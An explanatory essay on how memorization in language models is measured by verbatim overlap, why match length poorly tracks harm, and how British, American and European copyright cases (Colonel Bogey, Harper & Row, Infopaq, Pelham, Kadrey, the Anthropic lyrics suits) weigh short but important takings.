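# Measuring harmful memorization by distinctiveness rather than by verbatim overlap

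## How memorization is counted, and what a count leaves out

A large language model is a computer program that learns from a very large body of text, its training data, to continue whatever text a user gives it. Most of what it writes is new, but it occasionally reproduces a page of a novel or somebody's telephone number exactly as it appeared in the training data. Researchers say that the model has memorized such text, and over several years they have settled on fairly standard ways of counting it. Nearly all of these measure length, either as the number of consecutive words that match or as the share of a work that is reproduced. Judges in copyright cases and people who assess privacy leaks also want to know which words were reproduced. Longer matches are often more serious, but a long match may be harmless and a very short one serious.

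### Tokens, probabilities and stored text

Models process text as tokens, which are units from a fixed vocabulary, usually common words or fragments of rarer ones. Each family of models splits text differently. In *How Long Is a Piece of String?*, Roberts, Han and Albanie (2026) counted five tokens in "antidisestablishmentarianism" for the Grok models and nine for Llama 2.

For any run of tokens, the model gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. After "the cat sat on the", the token "mat" might get 60% and "floor" 10%. The program picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation. It can take the most probable token every time, which researchers call greedy decoding and which gives one fixed answer to each prompt. Or it can draw at random in proportion to the probabilities, and then the same prompt gives different answers on different tries. The probability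 of a whole passage is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each one calculated from everything before it:

P(x₁ … xₙ | prompt) = P(x₁ | prompt) × P(x₂ | prompt, x₁) × … × P(xₙ | prompt, x₁ … xₙ₋₁)

The probability that a model produces a given passage is the product of the probabilities it gives each successive token, so it falls quickly as the passage gets longer. In *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025) give the example of fifty tokens at 90% each, which have a combined probability of about 0.5% (0.9⁵⁰). A model that reliably produces a particular long passage must therefore give nearly every token a probability close to 1. When the passage comes from the training data, they argue, this almost always means that the model has memorized it.

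Memorization is the storage of a specific piece of training data in the model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts), in a form that the model could reproduce. Extraction is getting the model to output that piece. People use the two words interchangeably, but *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright* (Cooper, 2026) treats memorization as a fact about the model and extraction as a fact about its outputs. Researchers cannot read stored text directly from the weights, so they usually extract text and infer that the model had stored it. But a passage that fails to appear may still be in the weights, and another prompt might bring it out.

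### The prefix-continuation test

Carlini, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models*, gave the usual test for memorization its present form. They call a string extractable if it follows some prefix in the training data and the model, given that prefix, produces the string by greedy decoding. In their example, the training data contains "My phone number is 555-6789", and the number is extractable if the model completes "My phone number is" with "555-6789".

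In practice a tester draws a passage of, say, 100 tokens from the training data and cuts it in half. The first fifty tokens, the prefix, go to the model as the prompt. The model continues for fifty tokens, and the tester lays this continuation beside the fifty that really came next, the suffix. If all fifty agree, the passage counts as one success; if forty-nine agree, it counts as nothing. Successes divided by attempts give a memorization rate. (The suffix must not appear in the prompt. A chatbot that obeys "repeat after me" has shown only that it follows instructions.)

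Developers publish this number when they release models. *VaultGemma* (2025), Google's report on a model with a mathematical privacy guarantee, describes a test on roughly a million passages, each split into a fifty-token prompt and a fifty-token continuation. The test detected no memorization in that model but found some in every Gemma model without the guarantee.

A measured memorization rate depends on the test as much as on the model. Carlini and colleagues tested a 6-billion-parameter model on a sample deliberately weighted towards repeated text. The model reproduced 33% of the sequences when prompted with 50 tokens and 65% when prompted with 450. *Is Memorization Context-Sensitive?* (2026) found that adding context before the prefix also noticeably shifted the results for 32-token prefixes, and that the effect shrank at 64 and 128 tokens.

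The count also depends on how closely the model's output must match the training text. Google's definition of approximate memorization, as quoted by the International Center for Law & Economics (2026), allows a 10% edit distance. Edit distance is the number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turn one text into the other, so a fifty-token suffix may contain five errors and still count. According to the *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025), switching from the exact rule to this near-verbatim one raised the measured rate for the same models roughly 24-fold on average.

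The number of words in fifty tokens also varies. Cooper converts fifty tokens to roughly 37 words, in line with the common rule of thumb of 0.75 words per token. Carlini and colleagues counted an average of 25 words, or 127 characters, in the data they used. Roberts and colleagues call the rule of thumb an oversimplification because some tokenizers average about 0.6 words per token over the ten thousand most frequent English words, and words picked at random from a dictionary average between 0.35 and 0.45. At the dictionary rate, fifty tokens would be about 18 to 22 words. Counting in tokens unintentionally gives rare words slightly more weight, because they split into more tokens.

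### Scoring one sentence against another

Researchers have several other ways to score a match, and a small example brings out the differences. Suppose the training data contains a note to a house-sitter, fifteen words long if the code counts as one:

> The code for the back gate is 4471 and the bins go out on Monday.

A model produces:

> The code for the back gate is 2093 and the bins go out on Monday.

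Exact match asks whether the two are identical. They are not, so the score is zero.

The longest common substring is the longest unbroken run of words that both texts contain. Here two runs tie at seven words, one on each side of the code, so the measure is seven of fifteen words, or 47%.

To measure n-gram overlap, the tester lists every run of n consecutive words in each text and counts the runs that appear in both. With n = 3, each sentence has thirteen runs. Three of them include the code, so the sentences share the other ten. *Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better* (Lee, Ippolito and colleagues, 2021) uses a version called the Jaccard index, which divides the number of shared runs by the number of distinct runs across both texts. Here that gives 10 ÷ (13 + 13 − 10) = 10/16, or 63%.

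ROUGE-L comes from research on automatic summaries. It is based on the longest common subsequence, which is the longest series of words that appears in the same order in both texts, with gaps allowed. Here that is fourteen words, everything except the code. Recall is this number divided by the length of the source, and precision is the same number divided by the length of the output. The score is 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall). Both are 14/15, so ROUGE-L is 93%.

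Coverage is the fraction of a work that falls inside at least one counted match. It depends on the shortest match the tester counts. If the minimum is five words, both seven-word runs count and coverage is 14/15, again 93%, but if the minimum is eight, neither run counts and coverage is zero.

Now suppose that the model had instead written "Use 4471 at the back gate."

| Score against the note | Wrong code, same sentence | Right code, new sentence |
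|---|---|---|
| Exact match | no | no |
| Longest common substring | 7 words (47%) | 3 words (20%) |
| 3-gram overlap (Jaccard) | 63% | 6% |
| ROUGE-L | 93% | 29% |
| Coverage, runs of 5 words or more | 93% | 0% |
| Coverage, runs of 8 words or more | 0% | 0% |

When the scores for the two outputs differ, the useless output scores higher than the one that opens the gate. The output with the wrong code would even count as a match under a near-verbatim rule, since one substitution in fifteen words is under 10%. The scores correctly measure how much wording two texts share, but each of them gives "4471" the weight of one word, the same as "bins".

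The difficulty also arises outside invented notes. Savine (2024), in *AI Safety*, worked with a model fine-tuned (trained further) on reports of drug side effects and pointed out that continuations that all revealed information could have n-gram scores anywhere from 50% to 100%. Savine also lists alternatives, including a search for specified keywords, which would catch the gate code if someone had put it on the list. For now, the usual scores are still used together. *LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?* (2026) reports the next-fifty-tokens test, near-verbatim recall, and the average longest span.

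### What fifty tokens was meant to rule out

The fifty-token threshold comes from Lee and colleagues' work on deleting repeated passages from training data. They had to decide how long a repeat must be to count as a real duplicate. For each length, they calculated how often a stretch of text appeared again elsewhere in the same dataset. Stretches shorter than ten tokens often did. When they read matches of 25 tokens, they found no false positives, and they doubled that length to be safe.

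Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2023), in *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models*, reached the same number by a different method. They looked for overlaps involving news articles written after their largest training dataset was created. Excluding direct quotations, no overlap was longer than 25 tokens, and they too doubled the maximum, to 50.

Both groups were guarding against coincidental matches, and later measurements support that concern. In *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026) gave OLMo 2 32B the openings of Wikipedia passages from its training data. The model completed the next ten tokens correctly for 7.54% of them. On passages from after its training, which it could not have memorized (a negative control), the false-positive rate was 1.84%. Prediction alone can therefore account for about a quarter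 of the apparent extraction. At fifty tokens, the two rates were 0.74% and 0.04%.

Formulaic text needs more care because a model can continue it correctly without having memorized it. The Stanford AI Lab reports that the model Pythia 6.9B correctly continued a list of medical abbreviations that occurs once in its training data, but a version saved before training reached the list produced the same continuation. Nasr and colleagues address a cruder form of the problem by discarding strings such as repeated blank space and lists of numbers. With such precautions, a fifty-token match in ordinary prose is good evidence that the model has stored the passage.

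### Why a long match need not be a serious one

Readers easily take a published memorization rate for a measure of danger. They then treat the fifty-token threshold as a test of how serious the copying is, though nobody chose it for that purpose.

Lee and colleagues found one 61-word sentence repeated 61,036 times in a widely used web dataset. It is garbled advertising that begins "by combining fantastic ideas, interesting arrangements" and later mentions weddings. A model that recited it would meet the test for memorization, and coincidence could not explain the match, but it is hard to think of anyone this would harm. When Cooper and colleagues tested models on books published after the models' training, the passages that registered as extracted were copyright notices and popular quotations, which were presumably in the training data from other sources. The extraction was probably genuine,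 but it revealed almost nothing about those books.

Carlini (2025) writes in *What my privacy papers (don't) have to say about copyright* that almost all the text he and his co-authors extracted from ChatGPT was "rather boring boilerplate" found in many places on the internet. Lawyers on both sides of copyright disputes cite these results. For a privacy researcher, it hardly matters that the text is boilerplate, because a model that emits boilerplate from public training data would emit medical records if a hospital had trained it on those. But a copyright lawyer needs expressive text, which Carlini and his co-authors did not look for.

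The standard test can also miss short matches that are harmful. *Personal Information Parroting in Language Models* (2026) reports that the models it tested repeated about 3% of phone numbers in full, and area codes much more often. A phone number is far shorter than the fifty tokens the test requires, so it counts only if the model also reproduces the text around it. The whole passage then counts as much as a licence notice of the same length. Carlini and colleagues used a phone number to illustrate their definition, but the fifty-token suffix in their experiments would have missed that number on its own.

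Length does give some indication of harm. Among extracts from a single novel, the longer one is usually worse, if only because a reader who can get whole chapters from a model has less reason to buy the book. Cooper treats even this as a separate question of whether a copy could replace the original, which copyright lawyers call market substitution. Length is a fair guide when comparing a chapter with a paragraph of the same story, but a bad one when comparing a paragraph of advertising with a door code.

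### Distinctiveness and centrality

The count does not measure distinctiveness, meaning how strongly a passage points to one particular source, person or secret. Distinctiveness covers at least three properties, which do not always occur together.

A passage can be distinctive because it is hard to predict. *A Prior-Aware Metric for Efficiently Distinguishing Memorization from Generalization* (2026) tests for this by comparing a continuation's probability after its prefix with its probability on its own. The low-scoring examples ended with things like the names of places or political figures, which a model can supply without having stored the particular passage. Web searches for the high-scoring examples returned very few results. Surprisal, the negative logarithm of a text's probability, also measures how hard a text is to predict.

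A passage can also be distinctive because it identifies someone, and developers have begun to check memorized outputs for personal information. For Gemma 3, Google ran a detector over the outputs counted as memorized and found no personal information. The detector's rules are broad and tend to flag too much, so this result is somewhat reassuring. But Google ran the detector only on text that had already passed the length test, and a phone number alone would have been too short to pass.

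The creative sense concerns an author's own choices and is the one that matters most in copyright. The Laboratorium (2023) explains that copyright protects only original expression, such as the words of a poem or lines of source code. It does not protect facts or ideas, which anyone may restate in other words.

Centrality, a passage's importance to the work it comes from, is a separate property and does not depend on length. In a detective story, the sentence that names the murderer may be both the most important and the plainest.

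Text can be central to a document's purpose, hard to predict, identifying, or creative, and a notice about a lost dog shows that these properties don't always occur together. The heading, LOST DOG, is central, but it is predictable and identifies nobody. "If found, please tell the vicar" uses ordinary words, yet in a village with one vicar it identifies one person. The telephone number is hard to predict and identifying, but not creative. The owner's description of the dog's personality is the only creative part, and the search could do without it. If a printer fault left a string of random characters at the bottom, a score based on unpredictability alone would rate that string above everything else on the page.

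## Short takings from a march and a presidential memoir: British and American tests

Copyright judges were dealing with short but important passages long before language models existed. A British copyright owner has to show that the defendant took a "substantial part" of the work, and judges decide what is substantial by quality as well as quantity. American judges also consider both, at two different stages of a case. Later courts have relied heavily on two rulings against defendants who had used a small part of a work, one involving a military march and the other a president's memoirs.

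### Twenty seconds of "Colonel Bogey"

In 1933 the Prince of Wales opened a school at Holbrook in Suffolk. Paramount filmed the ceremony for a newsreel, and the soundtrack included part of "Colonel Bogey", played by a boys' band. Lieutenant F. J. Ricketts had written the march in 1914 under the name Kenneth J. Alford. Paramount had no licence to combine the music with film, so the publisher, Hawkes & Son, sued.

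Paramount replied that the excerpt was not substantial. It also relied on an exception in the Copyright Act 1911 for criticism, review and "newspaper summary", which did not mention film. The trial judge agreed with Paramount that twenty seconds of a four-minute piece was not a substantial part, according to the case history *Hawkes & Son (London) Ltd vs Paramount Film Service Ltd*. The Kinematograph Year Book (1935) reported that the three appeal judges watched the film at Paramount's private cinema in Wardour Street. All three then found for the publisher.

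The excerpt lasted only twenty seconds of a four-minute march, or about 8%. Their reason was that it contained the march's main theme, the tune by which people would recognize it. Lord Justice Slesser called the excerpt "a substantial, a vital, and an essential part".

The judges disagreed about how much music they had heard. One put it at 28 bars or more, lasting between fifty seconds and a minute, which would be 21% to 25% of the piece. He too thought the amount substantial, so the result cannot have depended on the exact length.

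In New Zealand, the Poverty Bay Herald's *News Film* (1934) took the ruling further and defined a substantial part as any part that anyone could recognise as coming from a particular piece. On that reading, a few notes of a very famous tune would be enough. Slesser's phrase is narrower, because "vital" and "essential" describe the passage's place in the march as well as the listener's ability to name it.

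The judges did not think Paramount had done anything terrible. The Master of the Rolls noted the publisher's view that newsreel companies could pay a small fee. Lord Justice Romer agreed with the result "with some regret", because Paramount had meant no harm and the decision would make newsreels harder to produce. The importance of the passage determined whether Paramount needed permission, but it did not measure how much damage the newsreel had caused.

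British judges have since applied the same reasoning to much smaller shares. CopyrightUser's *The Fateful Eight Seconds* describes a dispute over eight-second clips from cricket broadcasts lasting two hours or more, so each clip was about 0.1% of the whole. Mr Justice Arnold still held the clips substantial, because most of them showed highlights such as wickets and centuries. He gave weight to the clips' centrality even though the events they showed were not creative writing. The European test that grew out of Infopaq, a case about an eleven-word news extract, depends instead on the author's own creative choices.

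### Where quality enters American law

An American copyright owner must first prove infringement by showing that the defendant copied enough original expression to make the two works "substantially similar". Justice William Brennan wrote in his dissent in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Harper & Row v. Nation Enterprises* (1985) that, at this stage, a judge considers how closely the second author followed the first author's language and structure, and how much of them the second author took. He added that the amount has "a quantitative and a qualitative aspect".

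A defendant who has copied enough to infringe can still plead fair use, and has to prove it. The Copyright Act lists four factors for judges to weigh:

1. why and how the defendant used the work, including whether the use was commercial;
2. what kind of work it is, such as fact or fiction, published or unpublished;
3. the "amount and substantiality" of what the defendant took, compared with the whole work;
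4. how the use affects the work's market or value.

Courts consider quality again under the third factor, as part of "substantiality". Facts and ideas don't count in the owner's favor at either stage, even when a fact is the most important thing in the book.

### Three hundred words of Gerald Ford

Gerald Ford signed a contract for his memoirs in 1977. Two years later, with the book nearly finished, *Time* magazine agreed to pay $25,000 to print 7,500 words from his account of why he had pardoned Richard Nixon. Before *Time* could publish, someone secretly brought the manuscript to Victor Navasky, the editor of *The Nation*. Navasky quickly wrote a 2,250-word article that included 300 to 400 of Ford's own words. *Time* cancelled its extract and refused to pay the $12,500 it still owed.

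The memoirs ran to more than 200,000 words. Three hundred words is at most 0.15% of that, and four hundred is at most 0.2%. The same words made up 13% to 18% of the article. In ROUGE-L terms, the smaller percentage is recall and the larger is precision. Precision is almost ninety times recall here only because the denominators differ. The Act measures the amount copied against the original work, which would seem to favour the magazine.

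The Supreme Court nevertheless ruled against *The Nation* by six votes to three. Justice Sandra Day O'Connor accepted that the quotations were a small part of the memoirs by length, but she agreed with the trial judge that the magazine had taken "essentially the heart of the book". She cited an editor at *Time* who had described the pardon chapters as "the most interesting and moving parts of the entire manuscript". Navasky had picked some of the most powerful passages in those chapters, and he testified that a summary could not convey Ford's "absolute certainty" or show that the words came from the president. O'Connor concluded that he quoted the passages "precisely because they qualitatively embodied Ford's distinctive expression".

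She also reasoned that if a copier fills 13% of an article with someone else's words, those words must have value to both the copier and the original author. She cited an earlier case in which CBS had used 55 seconds of an 89-minute film, about 1%, and the court had found that amount substantial.

O'Connor's "distinctive expression" can be ordinary wording. Ford explained that he had pardoned Nixon partly "to get the monkey off my back one way or the other". The phrase is a cliché, and a language model would give most of the words after "monkey" a high probability. It was worth quoting because a president used it to explain pardoning his predecessor.

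The usual test for memorization, which requires an unbroken match of about fifty tokens, or 37 words, would also have missed some of the copying. Brennan's dissent lists six quotations with strong expressive content, about 240 words in total, and only three contain a run that long. Ford's fifty-word description of Nixon ill in hospital would count as a match, but his remark about the monkey would not.

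Besides the centrality of the quotations, the memoir's unpublished status counted against the magazine. O'Connor wrote that even substantial quotations might be fair in a review of a published book, but that an author's right to decide when his words first appear in public would ordinarily outweigh a claim of fair use. Ford's publishers had made everyone who saw the manuscript sign a confidentiality agreement, and they had already found a buyer for the extract. It is hard to say whether the magazine would have lost over the same 300 words without the secrecy and the cancelled payment. In 1992 Congress added a sentence to the Act stating that a work's unpublished status does not by itself rule out fair use. Most of the books in AI copyright cases were published before anyone trained a model on them, so their authors cannot rely on this part of the ruling.

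### What the dissent thought the heart was

Brennan argued that the majority had misread the trial judge. In his view, the judge had used "heart of the book" to mean the "totality" of Ford's facts and reflections, most of which copyright does not cover. The 300 quoted words were a small part of that totality.

He had a good example in Ford's account of his dealings with Ronald Reagan before the 1976 Republican convention, which ran to several hundred words. *The Nation* condensed it into one sentence, reporting that a misunderstanding may have kept Ford from choosing Reagan as his running mate. This may well have been the most newsworthy thing in the article, but it shares hardly any wording with the manuscript, and the magazine was free to print it.

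Brennan therefore doubted that the quotations had made the publishers lose their deal with *Time*, since the facts alone might have done so. Ford's contract acknowledged that the rights would lose much of their value if he discussed his "unique information" in public before the book came out. Brennan agreed that the six quotations were of high quality but thought a news report could fairly include them, because readers would understand a president's motives better in his own words. He gave the 13% little weight because the Act requires courts to compare the copied portion with the original work, not with the copier's article.

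Brennan seems to have been right about what the trial judge meant, but the majority also had Navasky's testimony, which was about the quoted words themselves. Brennan's point about the market is harder to answer, because nobody had separated the harm done by Ford's sentences from the harm done by his news. O'Connor required the magazine to prove that *Time* would have cancelled anyway, which decided the case without establishing what had caused the loss.

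### When taking the heart is fair

The rap group 2 Live Crew copied the opening bass riff and first line of Roy Orbison's "Oh, Pretty Woman" and followed them with crude verses that mocked the song's romance. An appeals court ruled that the group had taken too much because it had built its own song around the heart of Orbison's. The U.S. Supreme Court disagreed in *Campbell v. Acuff-Rose Music, Inc.* (1994).

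A parody works only if the audience can tell what it is about, and the justices noted that people recognise a song by its "most distinctive or memorable features". Few listeners would have understood the joke if 2 Live Crew had copied a forgettable line from the middle. Under the third factor, then, judges should consider whether the amount taken was reasonable for the purpose and "what else the parodist did besides go to the heart". The group had departed from Orbison's words after the first line and added its own sounds, and the justices held that it had not taken too much of the lyrics. They sent the case back because the repeated riff still needed a decision and the group had offered no evidence about the market for rap versions.

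Recognisability counted against Paramount and in favour of 2 Live Crew. A distinctiveness score would presumably have been high in both cases, since both defendants used the best-known part of the work. Such a score could help a judge decide whether the part taken was important, but not whether the copier had a good reason for taking it.

The *Campbell* opinion also described the heart of Ford's book slightly differently, as the part "most likely to be newsworthy and important in licensing serialization", whereas O'Connor had stressed Ford's distinctive expression. Newsworthiness is closer to market value than to distinctiveness, and it raises Brennan's objection again, because a passage is often newsworthy for the facts in it.

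### Judging importance after the event

A judge decides whether a passage was central already knowing that the defendant took it. The owner has every reason to call it the best part, and the defendant to call it ordinary. O'Connor's use of the 13% makes this problem worse, because if copying a passage is evidence of its value, almost any prominent quotation can look like the heart of the book.

The objection is weaker where the evidence of importance predates the dispute. *Time* had chosen the pardon chapters and put a price on them before *The Nation* published its article. Any musician can find the main theme of "Colonel Bogey" in the score. A cricket follower could list the important moments of a match without knowing which clips had gone online. The evidence that Ford's individual sentences were important was weaker, since it came largely from the man who had selected them.

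With a language model, there may be no one like Navasky who chose which passages to quote. A passage appears because of the model's weights and somebody's prompt, which does not show that anyone thought it important. If an expert for the copyright owner tries a thousand prompts and presents the most striking result, the choice reflects the expert's judgement. It would be fairer to have readers mark the important passages in a work before they see what the model reproduced.

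### Fifty words from Llama

Thirteen authors, most of them famous fiction writers, sued Meta for downloading their books from pirate libraries and training its Llama models on them. In *Kadrey v. Meta Platforms, Inc.* (2025), Judge Vince Chhabria of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled for Meta. He wrote that training on protected works without permission would be illegal in many circumstances, but he had to decide on the evidence, and the evidence about outputs was weak. Neither side's expert said that Llama could reproduce more than 50 words from any of the books, even with prompts designed to make it do so. The plaintiffs' own expert conceded that it would not produce "any significant percentage" of them.

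Chhabria applied this finding to two of the fair-use factors. Under the third factor, he held that although Meta had copied every book in full, the amount copied in training mattered little because users would never receive a meaningful amount of the text. He also held that copying whole books was reasonable for Meta's purpose because they train a model better than halves. Under the fourth factor, he decided that such small fragments would not compete with the books. He compared them with the snippets in Google Books, which an appeals court had allowed even though a determined user could see up to 16% of a book.

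The share of a work that someone takes turns out to be a poor guide to the result:

| What the defendant used | Share of the work | Result |
|---|---|---|
| "Colonel Bogey" in a newsreel | about 8% | substantial part |
| Film extract on CBS | about 1% | substantial |
| Ford's memoirs in *The Nation* | about 0.15% | not fair use |
| One cricket clip | about 0.1% | substantial part |
| Google Books snippets | up to 16% | fair use |

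The comparison is rough because the judges were not all answering the same legal question and Google's snippets were scattered. But on these figures Google, the only defendant that won, had shown the largest share of the work.

Fifty words is about 0.06% of an 80,000-word novel, and it is also how much *The Nation* quoted from Ford's hospital scene. The headnotes to *Kadrey* include the rule that a small portion may be significant if it is the heart of the work, so the word count could not have settled every case. It was a reasonable basis for this one because Chhabria was considering whether people would read Llama's output instead of buying a published book, and it is difficult to think of any fifty words from a novel that would have that effect.

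He thought another argument was much more promising, namely that a model might flood the market with new books that compete with the old ones without copying a sentence from them. The authors had barely argued this and offered no evidence for it. If they had, no measure of memorized text would have helped, however it was weighted, because there would have been no matching text to measure.

### A claim nobody made in *Bartz*

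Judge William Alsup had ruled two days earlier in *Bartz v. Anthropic*, a case about books used to train Anthropic's Claude models. *Copywrong* (2025), the law firm MBHB's comparison of the decisions, notes that Alsup and Chhabria both found training to be fair use, for substantially different reasons, and that Anthropic's victory was only partial. Alsup thought competition from a trained model was no more a copyright problem than competition from schoolchildren taught to write well, an analogy Chhabria called inapt.

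The plaintiffs in *Bartz* did not claim that Claude had given users infringing copies of their books. *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*, a research paper quoted in Authors Alliance's *On Memorization*, describes the absence of such outputs as a key factor in both *Bartz* and *Kadrey*. In *Kadrey*, experts had tried to extract the books and reported the results. That question did not arise in *Bartz*, so the ruling is not evidence of how much Claude could reproduce.

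Law professor Matthew Sag argues that judges need an assessment of both the nature and the extent of memorization before they can say whether it matters. In *The Fallacy of Compression*, he adds that the important thing for fair use is what reaches the service people actually use. (Whether a model is itself a copy of the works it has memorized is a separate question.) Authors Alliance, a group that generally favours broad fair use, similarly argues that a passage reproduced without the rest of a book does not compete in the same market. This argument is fairly persuasive for a novel but much less so for a song.

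### Lyrics from Claude

Fifty words would be a fifth of a 250-word lyric, and a chatbot can easily print the whole lyric in one reply. The music publishers suing Anthropic therefore have a kind of evidence that the plaintiffs in *Kadrey* lacked. In March 2026, Universal, Concord and ABKCO asked Judge Eumi Lee to rule that Anthropic had infringed the lyrics of 499 songs. According to PayAuthors' *Music publishers ask Judge Lee to rule that Anthropic infringed lyrics* (2026), they say that Claude produced the lyrics on request, along with distorted versions and newly written substitutes. They argue that *Bartz* and *Kadrey* are different because the plaintiffs in those cases showed no infringing output. Authors Alliance reports that their motion also quotes an internal Anthropic document saying that models like Claude "memorize A LOT".

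Anthropic filed its own motion in April. It argues that training on lyrics, among billions of other works, is transformative fair use, and that anyone who prompts Claude for a lyric is the direct infringer. It also says that many of the outputs in evidence came from prompts by the publishers' own agents, and that it has long used safeguards against reproducing lyrics and later strengthened them. PayAuthors' *Anthropic asks for summary judgment against the music publishers* (2026) summarises these arguments. If Anthropic is right about the prompts, the outputs are still evidence of what Claude was able to reproduce, but they are weak evidence of how often ordinary users received lyrics.

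PayAuthors' *Publishers answer that Anthropic's own claim it does not need their lyrics* (2026) describes the publishers' August reply to Anthropic's statement that it had no particular need for these lyrics. The publishers argue that if that is true, Anthropic had no good reason to copy them, and that Claude's answers to requests for lyrics show the real reason it copied them.

A separate suit by music publishers covers far more songs. Law360's *Music Publishers Fight To Keep $3B Anthropic IP Case Alive* describes a $3 billion claim over sheet music and songbooks. On 4 November 2026 a federal judge in California dismissed claims against Anthropic and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, over more than 20,000 songs. Law360's *Anthropic And CEO Beat Lyric Infringement Claims, For Now* reported that the publishers may amend their complaint.

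Judge Lee heard the motions about the 499 songs on 21 October 2026 and had not ruled by 24 October, when PayAuthors updated its account. Much of the difficulty seems to be sorting the outputs. At that hearing she suggested that "mash-up" lyrics might be fair use and wondered how to "slice and dice" the case, according to Law360's *Anthropic's Lyric 'Mash Up' May Be Fair Use, Judge Says*. At another on 30 October, she called Anthropic's fair-use arguments "slippery" and complained that she could not get clear answers about the categories of output, according to Law360's *'I Can't Get An Answer'*.

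A word count can identify a lyric that Claude reproduced in full, and it can usually identify one that has nothing in common with the original. Mash-ups are harder to classify. Suppose a new song has three original verses and a chorus built on the best-known line of an old song. The overlap would be only a few words, but they might well be the heart of the old song. *Campbell* would help Anthropic if the new song made fun of the old one. If the new song used the line only because it makes a good chorus, it would look more like Paramount's newsreel.

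## An eleven-word news extract: the European tests of originality and recognisability

Courts in the European Union would ask whether that borrowed chorus line contained some of the songwriter's own creative choices, and whether anyone could recognise those choices in the new song. They would not need to decide whether the line was the heart of the old song. The Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, developed this test in disputes over a newspaper clipping service, a two-second drum sample and some furniture. It answers national judges' questions about EU law and leaves them to decide who wins, so it never decided whether the eleven words in its best-known copyright ruling were original.

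### Five words on either side

Infopaq, a Danish company, sent its customers summaries of newspaper articles. Its staff cut the spines off the papers and scanned the pages, and software turned the scans into text. A program then looked for words that the customers had chosen. Wherever it found one, it saved that word together with the five words before it and the five after it, and noted how far into the text the word came. The Court of Justice's *Infopaq International A/S v Danske Dagblades Forening* (2009) gives an example from 73% of the way through an article: "a forthcoming sale of the telecommunications group TDC which is expected to be bought". (The English translation runs to fourteen words.)

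The Danish newspaper publishers' association said that Infopaq needed permission. Infopaq sued to establish that it did not, and the case reached Denmark's supreme court, which asked the European Court of Justice whether storing and printing eleven words could count as reproducing part of an article.

The Court of Justice held that copyright covers a work only if it is original, in the sense that it is "its author's own intellectual creation". Nothing in the legislation treats parts of a work differently, so copyright also covers any part that contains "the expression of the intellectual creation of the author of the work". A single word can never qualify, because a writer creates something original only through the "choice, sequence and combination" of words. But the court did not rule out that "certain isolated sentences, or even certain parts of sentences" could qualify.

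Eleven words can therefore be enough, but the Court expressly left the Danish judges to decide whether these eleven were. The TDC extract looks like a weak candidate, since any business reporter might have described a likely sale in much the same words.

Infopaq lost a separate argument, that its copying fell under an exception for temporary copies. The Court replied that a printed sheet lasts until somebody destroys it, and concluded that Infopaq could not run the process without permission. This part of the ruling does not establish that the eleven words were original, because a company needs an exception only if it has reproduced something protected.

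Solicitors Journal's *Read between the lines* shows how much depends on which words a program catches. An eleven-word extract from the article itself, beginning partway through a case reference and ending on "a", is meaningless, even though it is longer than the ten-word "To be, or not to be: that is the question". The extract probably appears nowhere else, so a search engine would trace it to its source. It is distinctive in the sense of pointing to one document, but it contains none of the creative choices the Court was looking for. Hamlet's line appears on many web pages, and a language model would find its second half very easy to predict. A score based on rarity or surprisal would therefore wrongly rank the meaningless extract above Hamlet's line.

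The Court also considered several extracts from the same article. Infopaq's customers often used several search words, and the extracts together might reconstruct "lengthy fragments" that showed the article's originality. If the search words appeared ten times in a 400-word article and the extracts did not overlap, Infopaq would print 110 words, more than a quarter of the article. The usual fifty-token test would count none of them. Coverage with a minimum of ten words would count them all, but it would not measure whether they contained anything creative.

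### Two seconds of Kraftwerk

Kraftwerk released "Metall auf Metall" in 1977. Twenty years later, Moses Pelham and Martin Haas copied about two seconds of its rhythm and looped them through their own song, "Nur mir". Two members of Kraftwerk sued, mainly as producers of the recording. A producer's right protects the money and effort that go into making a record, so they did not have to show that the two seconds of rhythm were original.

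In *Pelham* (2019), the Court of Justice held that a producer can forbid the use of a sample, "even if very short". It made an exception for a sample that appears in the new recording "in a modified form unrecognisable to the ear". Sampling is a form of artistic expression, which the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights protects, and the court reasoned that a sample nobody can recognise does not stop the producer from earning a return on the original record.

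The amount taken mattered more for a separate right, the right to distribute copies. The Court of Justice held that a record is a "copy" of another only if it contains all or a substantial part of the other's sounds, because only such a record could replace the original in the shops and reduce its sales. Reproduction required no minimum length, so "Nur mir" could reproduce part of Kraftwerk's recording without being a copy of it.

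Recognisability could also help a sampler. EU law allows quotation, and the judges held that a sample can be a quotation if the new work enters into "dialogue" with the old one. Listeners can follow that dialogue only if they can identify the older work. 2 Live Crew's parody similarly depended on recognition. In April 2026 the Court returned to sampling and clarified when a musician can defend it as pastiche, as Agence Europe's *EU Court of Justice clarifies scope of exception for ‘pastiche’* reports.

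### Creative elements in tables and shelves

The Court dealt with originality and recognisability together in a judgment of 4 December 2025 about furniture. A Swedish manufacturer, Asplund, complained that the retailer Mio was selling dining tables very similar to its own. The Swiss maker of the USM Haller shelving system made a similar complaint about a German online shop, konektra. Courts in Sweden and Germany asked the Court when copyright protects useful objects and how to tell whether someone has infringed it.

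According to the Court of Justice's press release on the judgment, *Copyright protection for utilitarian objects is subject to the same requirements* (2025), a court must determine whether creative elements "have been reproduced in a recognisable manner in the allegedly infringing subject matter". Creative elements are those that reflect the author's free choices and personality. Choices dictated by technical needs do not count, nor do free choices that leave no personal mark on the object. IPPT's *CJEU about the originality, concept of work and copyright infringement* (2025) adds that judges cannot presume that a choice was creative and must "seek out and identify" the creative choices in the object itself.

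A judge comparing a chatbot's answer with a story would therefore first identify the story's creative elements, then check whether the answer contains any of them in a recognisable form. Because the European test requires both creativity and recognisability, it is narrower than the New Zealand newspaper's reading of "Colonel Bogey", under which recognition alone was enough. Even if readers recognise a company's standard disclaimer, the company would still need to show that someone made creative choices in writing it.

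The Court of Justice called two other considerations irrelevant. One was whether the two objects make "the same overall visual impression", which is a test for registered designs. Two tables may look very similar because both makers followed the same fashion, and a new piece of furniture may look quite different as a whole but still contain a creative detail from an older one.

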